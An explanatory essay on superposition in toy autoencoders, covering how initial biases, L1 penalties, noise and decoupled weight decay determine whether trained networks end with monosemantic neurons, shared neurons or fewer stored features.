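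h = ReLU(W₁Pf + b)

f′ = W₂h

Here f is the list of features. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b, but not P. Each feature is active with probability p = 1/64, so an input has eight active features on average. The hidden layer usually has 1,024 neurons, two for every feature. To test a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues switched on one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of all its responses. They called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

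They first varied only the learning rate. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. The final losses were the same or slightly lower at the higher rates.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried the more direct intervention of lowering all the starting biases by 1. At the start of training, the typical input to a neuron is only about √p, or 1/8, in size. With biases near −1, no neuron is active and the gradient is zero. They therefore shrank the biases slightly toward zero at every step, until some neurons became active and the ordinary gradient could train them. They stopped this shrinking for the second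 half of training, so that the final networks would be minima of the original loss.

This gave highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested, and at most widths it did not visibly raise the loss. Compared with an ordinary start, the loss was slightly lower with more than 512 neurons, slightly higher with 256 to 512, and not visibly different with 16 to 128.

On a second task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks instead had lower losses, so the other runs had missed a better solution. Someone who thinks toy-model results describe the best solution can treat those runs as failures to find it.

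### Why equal loss matters

It can't do the same for the decompression task, because neither kind of network failed. Training again and keeping the run with the lowest loss would not settle how many neurons are monosemantic either. That number can be roughly predicted from the starting biases, but not from the loss function alone, however good the optimizer. So networks that reach equal loss with different structures are stronger evidence that training selects the structure than a run that gets stuck at a higher loss.

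Jermyn and colleagues only weakly believe that the two kinds of network lie in separate basins. They base this on the number of monosemantic neurons, which mostly stops changing once the loss is flat. But that number kept rising when some features were much rarer than others, probably because the network was still learning the rarest ones. Some of the networks trained at low learning rates may therefore have been unfinished. This is a smaller worry because lowering the biases led to monosemantic networks even at the lowest learning rate.

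The task also limits what the experiment shows. Because P is fixed, one function has the lowest squared error, the one that outputs the average value of each feature given the 64 compressed numbers. Two networks close to that optimum must compute nearly the same function, even if their neurons look very different. In the original phase diagrams, by contrast, a network that drops a feature computes a different function from one that stores it. Jermyn and colleagues therefore show that training selects the internal structure, but not that it selects which features survive.

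They also plotted something close to a phase diagram, with the starting bias on one axis and the activation density on the other. The number of monosemantic neurons fell sharply where the starting bias rose above about −√p. At any fixed density, crossing this boundary changes the starting point but not the loss function.

With the starting bias held at −1, the share of monosemantic neurons was highest near p = 1/32. It fell for sparser data because learning was slower, and the biases had largely shrunk away before the networks had learned most features. When Jermyn and colleagues shrank the biases more slowly, the share for sparser data rose. The drop therefore came from the training schedule, not from very sparse data favouring polysemantic neurons.

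The drop for denser data probably does reflect the task. It starts when an average input has about 16 active features and is nearly complete at 128. Somewhere in this range, 64 numbers stop being enough to recover the features exactly.

### Two features on one neuron

In Jermyn and colleagues' work, one has to judge from loss curves whether two solutions are equally good. In a simpler model, the solutions are exactly equally good. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. An earlier online report of this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism.

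The model is the toy autoencoder without biases, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features (m ≥ n). Exactly one feature is active in each input, with value 1. The loss includes an *L1 penalty*, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values in the hidden layer. Since only one feature is active at a time, the total loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

where ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in column i.

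Each column starts with small random weights to all m neurons. Ignoring interference and a constant factor, the size of a single weight w in column i changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|w| − λ

The first term makes larger weights grow faster, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same rate. Weights above the threshold λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and weights below it shrink to zero. The threshold rises as the column's length approaches 1, eliminating more weights until only one remains, usually the one that was largest at the start. This takes a time of order 1/λ.

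Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them usually loses its place on that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative, the ReLU removes it, and both features stay. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

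n²/(4m)

For n = 256, that gives 64 shared neurons when m = 256 and 4 when m = 4,096. Networks trained over this range followed the predicted trend, and the report describes the constant ¼ as "fairly accurate". Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of shared ones, so eliminating them by adding width would take on the order of n² neurons.

Every solution with between 0 and n/2 shared neurons has exactly the same lowest possible loss, including the penalty. For a column of a given length, the penalty is lowest when only one weight is nonzero, whether or not the neuron also represents another feature, and two opposite weights on one neuron cause no interference. The formula n²/(4m) therefore describes only the starting weights and what training does with them.

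The model assumes that two features on the same neuron are never active together and so cause no error, which favours this result. In the discussion below the report, a commenter predicted that sharing would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features were active independently. A short calculation, which comes from neither source, suggests that this depends on the penalty. Suppose two features with density p and values between 0 and 1 share a neuron while another neuron is free. Turning one of the columns by a small angle φ towards the free neuron lowers the reconstruction error by about p²φ²/6 but adds about λpφ/2 to the penalty. For small enough angles, the increase in the penalty is larger than the reduction in error, so the shared neuron is still a local minimum, although it is no longer optimal.

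If the penalty is weak, the barrier is low, and noise from random batches might carry the weights over it. Without the penalty, there is no barrier, and even a slight turn lowers the loss. This fits Bal's control networks, which lacked the penalty and gave every feature its own dimension once they had trained long enough. Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons, like regularisation, can lead to shared neurons.

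### A shared neuron is not yet superposition

The phase diagrams plot the lengths of the columns and the overlaps between them, not how many features a neuron responds to. For example, if two features in two dimensions have columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2, both neurons respond to both features. But the columns are perpendicular, so there is no interference and no superposition.

Scherlis and colleagues also point out that a shortage of neurons is only one of several causes of polysemanticity. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that in the language model GPT-2, short explanations written by another model captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. This suggests that most of the neurons do not represent one simple concept, but it does not measure the angles between feature directions. Shi and colleagues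 count a case as superposition only if the feature directions are not perpendicular and a stated decoder can recover the features. Showing that a network represents more features than its m dimensions also requires counting the recoverable features and finding more than m.

In the accidental pairs that Lecomte and colleagues describe, the two columns point in opposite directions, so each feature has a dimensionality of ½, as in any antipodal pair. But the network has at least as many neurons as features, so the features don't have to share a dimension. A measured dimensionality of ½ therefore doesn't show whether a network had too few neurons to give each feature its own dimension.

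In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, a matrix P fixed before training does all the compressing. Training changes how the neurons decode the features, but not the overlaps between the compressed features.

### When a penalty changes the problem

Jermyn and colleagues compared lowering the biases with adding an L1 penalty on the neurons' activity, and the two methods gave similarly monosemantic networks. They describe the first method as using the path dependence of training and the second as shifting the loss landscape. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, is harder to classify this way.

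Suppose we add a penalty (γ/2)‖W‖² to the reconstruction loss L. With learning rate η, a step of plain gradient descent is then

W ← W − η(∇L + γW) = (1 − ηγ)W − η∇L

Shrinking the weights is equivalent here to adding a penalty to the loss. This kind of weight decay is therefore part of the objective, and training moves the network toward a minimum of the penalised loss. If the network's structure changes as a result, that is not evidence against the view that toy-model results describe the best solution.

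Adam breaks this equivalence because it divides each gradient by its usual size. If the penalty is in the loss, Adam rescales its gradient too. AdamW rescales only the gradient of L and then shrinks the weights separately, which is called *decoupled* weight decay. Write g for the average gradient of L with respect to a weight w, and σ for the typical size of the random variation between batches. When this variation dominates, a simplified version of the AdamW step is on average

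−η(g/σ + γw)

With decoupled weight decay, the weight settles where g = −γσw, whereas the penalised loss has its minimum where g = −γw. The effective penalty strength is therefore γσ. Because σ shrinks as batches get larger, quadrupling the batch size halves this strength. The point where the weight settles depends on the batch size as well as on the loss and γ, so decoupled weight decay is part of the update rule rather than the loss.

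If decoupled decay stays on until the end, the network generally does not end at a minimum of L, so it does not fit the selection reading either. To find out what the decay did, we can switch it off and continue training. If the structure disappears, the decay was keeping the network away from a minimum. If the structure remains after the network has converged, the decay steered training into a different minimum of the original loss. Jermyn and colleagues did this with their biases, turning off the shrinking halfway through training.

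Noise can also change either the objective or the training procedure. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every hidden activation raises the expected squared error by σ²‖W‖², as long as the outputs stay positive. This increase is a penalty on squared weights, so the noise changes the objective. Choosing batches at random leaves the expected loss unchanged, so the noise it introduces is part of the training procedure.

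*Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* shows how much a penalty inside the loss can do to the original diagram for two features in one dimension. The post writes the penalty as λ‖W‖² and redraws both the calculated and the trained diagram for values of λ up to 0.1. For equally important features, the formulas for its four candidates give these losses:

| Weights | Loss with the penalty |
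|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 2p/3 |
| [1, 0] | p/3 + λ |
| [1, −1] | p²/3 + 2λ |

The fourth candidate, [0, 1], has the same loss as [1, 0]. With λ = 0.05, the antipodal pair is best only when p is between about 0.18 and 0.82, instead of at every density below 1, and storing nothing is best when p is below 0.15. When λ is above 1/12, the pair is never best.

The trained diagrams in the post are noisy and match the calculated ones imperfectly, but they too lose superposition as the penalty grows.

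### Weight decay in compressed networks

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Their model is nearly the original toy model, except that some features are active more often than others. They built the decay into a modified AdamW, so it is part of the update rule. When the decay coefficient γ is positive, it shrinks the columns of the weight matrix as usual, and when γ is negative, it pulls each column towards length 1.

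With 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, they varied γ from −1 to 1 and counted the features whose columns were longer than ½. At the negative end, nearly all features exceeded that length. With large positive γ, the count was roughly the number of dimensions, which means little or no superposition. The count changed smoothly with γ across a range of feature frequencies. Varying γ did not change the data, so sparsity alone does not determine how many features a trained network stores.

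A rough estimate, not from the paper, shows that these networks are not minimising the corresponding penalised loss. Suppose feature frequencies are proportional to 1/rank and one feature is active per input on average, as in the paper's standard setting. If the loss included (γ/2)‖W‖², only about five features would keep columns longer than ½ at γ = 0.1, and none would at γ = 1, even without interference. The networks trained with decoupled decay kept many more columns above that length, presumably because the rescaling in AdamW makes the effective penalty much weaker.

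The weakly superposed networks are not at the optimum of the reconstruction loss either, because the strongly superposed ones had lower losses at the same width. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' theory. For 1,000 equally frequent features with one active on average, their formula gives a critical width of about 7, so a network with 10 or more dimensions should represent all of them. The feature frequencies in these experiments are unequal, so the formula is only a guide, but it suggests that negative γ keeps the network near the solution that minimizes the loss, while positive γ moves it away.

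Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied how the features are arranged rather than their number. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, after they removed very common words such as prepositions. Each input records which of these words appear in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Words on the same subject often occur together, so the features are correlated.

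Interference between related words can be useful. If "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, a positive overlap between their columns helps the network reconstruct both. In a network with 200 dimensions, the columns formed clusters of related words. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

They explain this by comparing total squared column lengths. A network that gives every feature a column of length 1 and uses the ReLU to remove interference has ‖W‖² ≈ n, or 10,000. One that projects the data onto its m main directions of variation, as a linear autoencoder does, has ‖W‖² = m, or 200 in the narrow network. A penalty on squared weights is 50 times smaller for the second solution, which can therefore have the lower penalised loss even if it reconstructs the input somewhat less well.

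This argument concerns the optimum of a penalised loss, so if it is right, the clusters are not evidence that training selects the solution. Narrowing the hidden layer can also produce the change without weight decay. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations form a circle, the features formed a circle when the hidden layer had fewer than six dimensions and antipodal pairs when it had six to ten.

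The argument also depends on correlations between features. Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlated features tend to get perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there is no room, and sometimes merge into one. Independent features with equal variance have no main directions, so a projection onto m dimensions loses the rest of the variation. So for the independent features of the original phase diagrams, we should expect weight decay to remove features, as Liu and colleagues found, rather than cluster them.

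### Spare width and the neuron basis

One objection is that the clearest results come from models that differ from the original compressed model in two ways. Lecomte and colleagues gave their networks at least one neuron per feature, and Jermyn and colleagues usually gave theirs two, while the original has fewer neurons than features. Both models also have something that distinguishes individual neurons from other directions in the hidden space, a penalty in one and a hidden ReLU in the other, and the original has nothing like this.

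Training can select the structure even without spare neurons. Jermyn and colleagues got more monosemantic neurons without visibly increasing the loss, with as few as 16 neurons for 512 features. Chen and colleagues' runs of the original model, with six features in two dimensions, also ended at different minima. But with spare neurons, many arrangements can have the same loss, whereas the pentagon and the hexagon have clearly different losses. The argument from equal loss therefore applies to the small phase diagrams only in special cases, such as which of several identical features a network drops.

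The objection about neurons is harder to answer. Counting monosemantic neurons is meaningless in a model whose hidden layer can rotate freely, and the count n²/(4m) cannot shift a border in the original diagrams. Lowering the biases would also have a different effect in the original model, because its biases are at the output. If they all started at −1 and the weight columns started short, every output would be zero and no weight would receive a gradient. The whole diagram would then show dropped features, whatever the optimum was. That start is too extreme for a real experiment, but milder negative biases could leave some features silent, as in the pentagons that trapped training runs.

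The objection does not apply to the networks of Liu and colleagues, which are compressed and have no special neuron directions. It is still unclear whether the effect of weight decay in these networks would last after the decay is removed. An experiment could test this by taking networks trained with positive and negative γ and continuing to train them on the plain reconstruction loss until they converged. If they still stored different numbers of features, the original model would have several end points for the same data, and the earlier decay would have determined which one each network reached.
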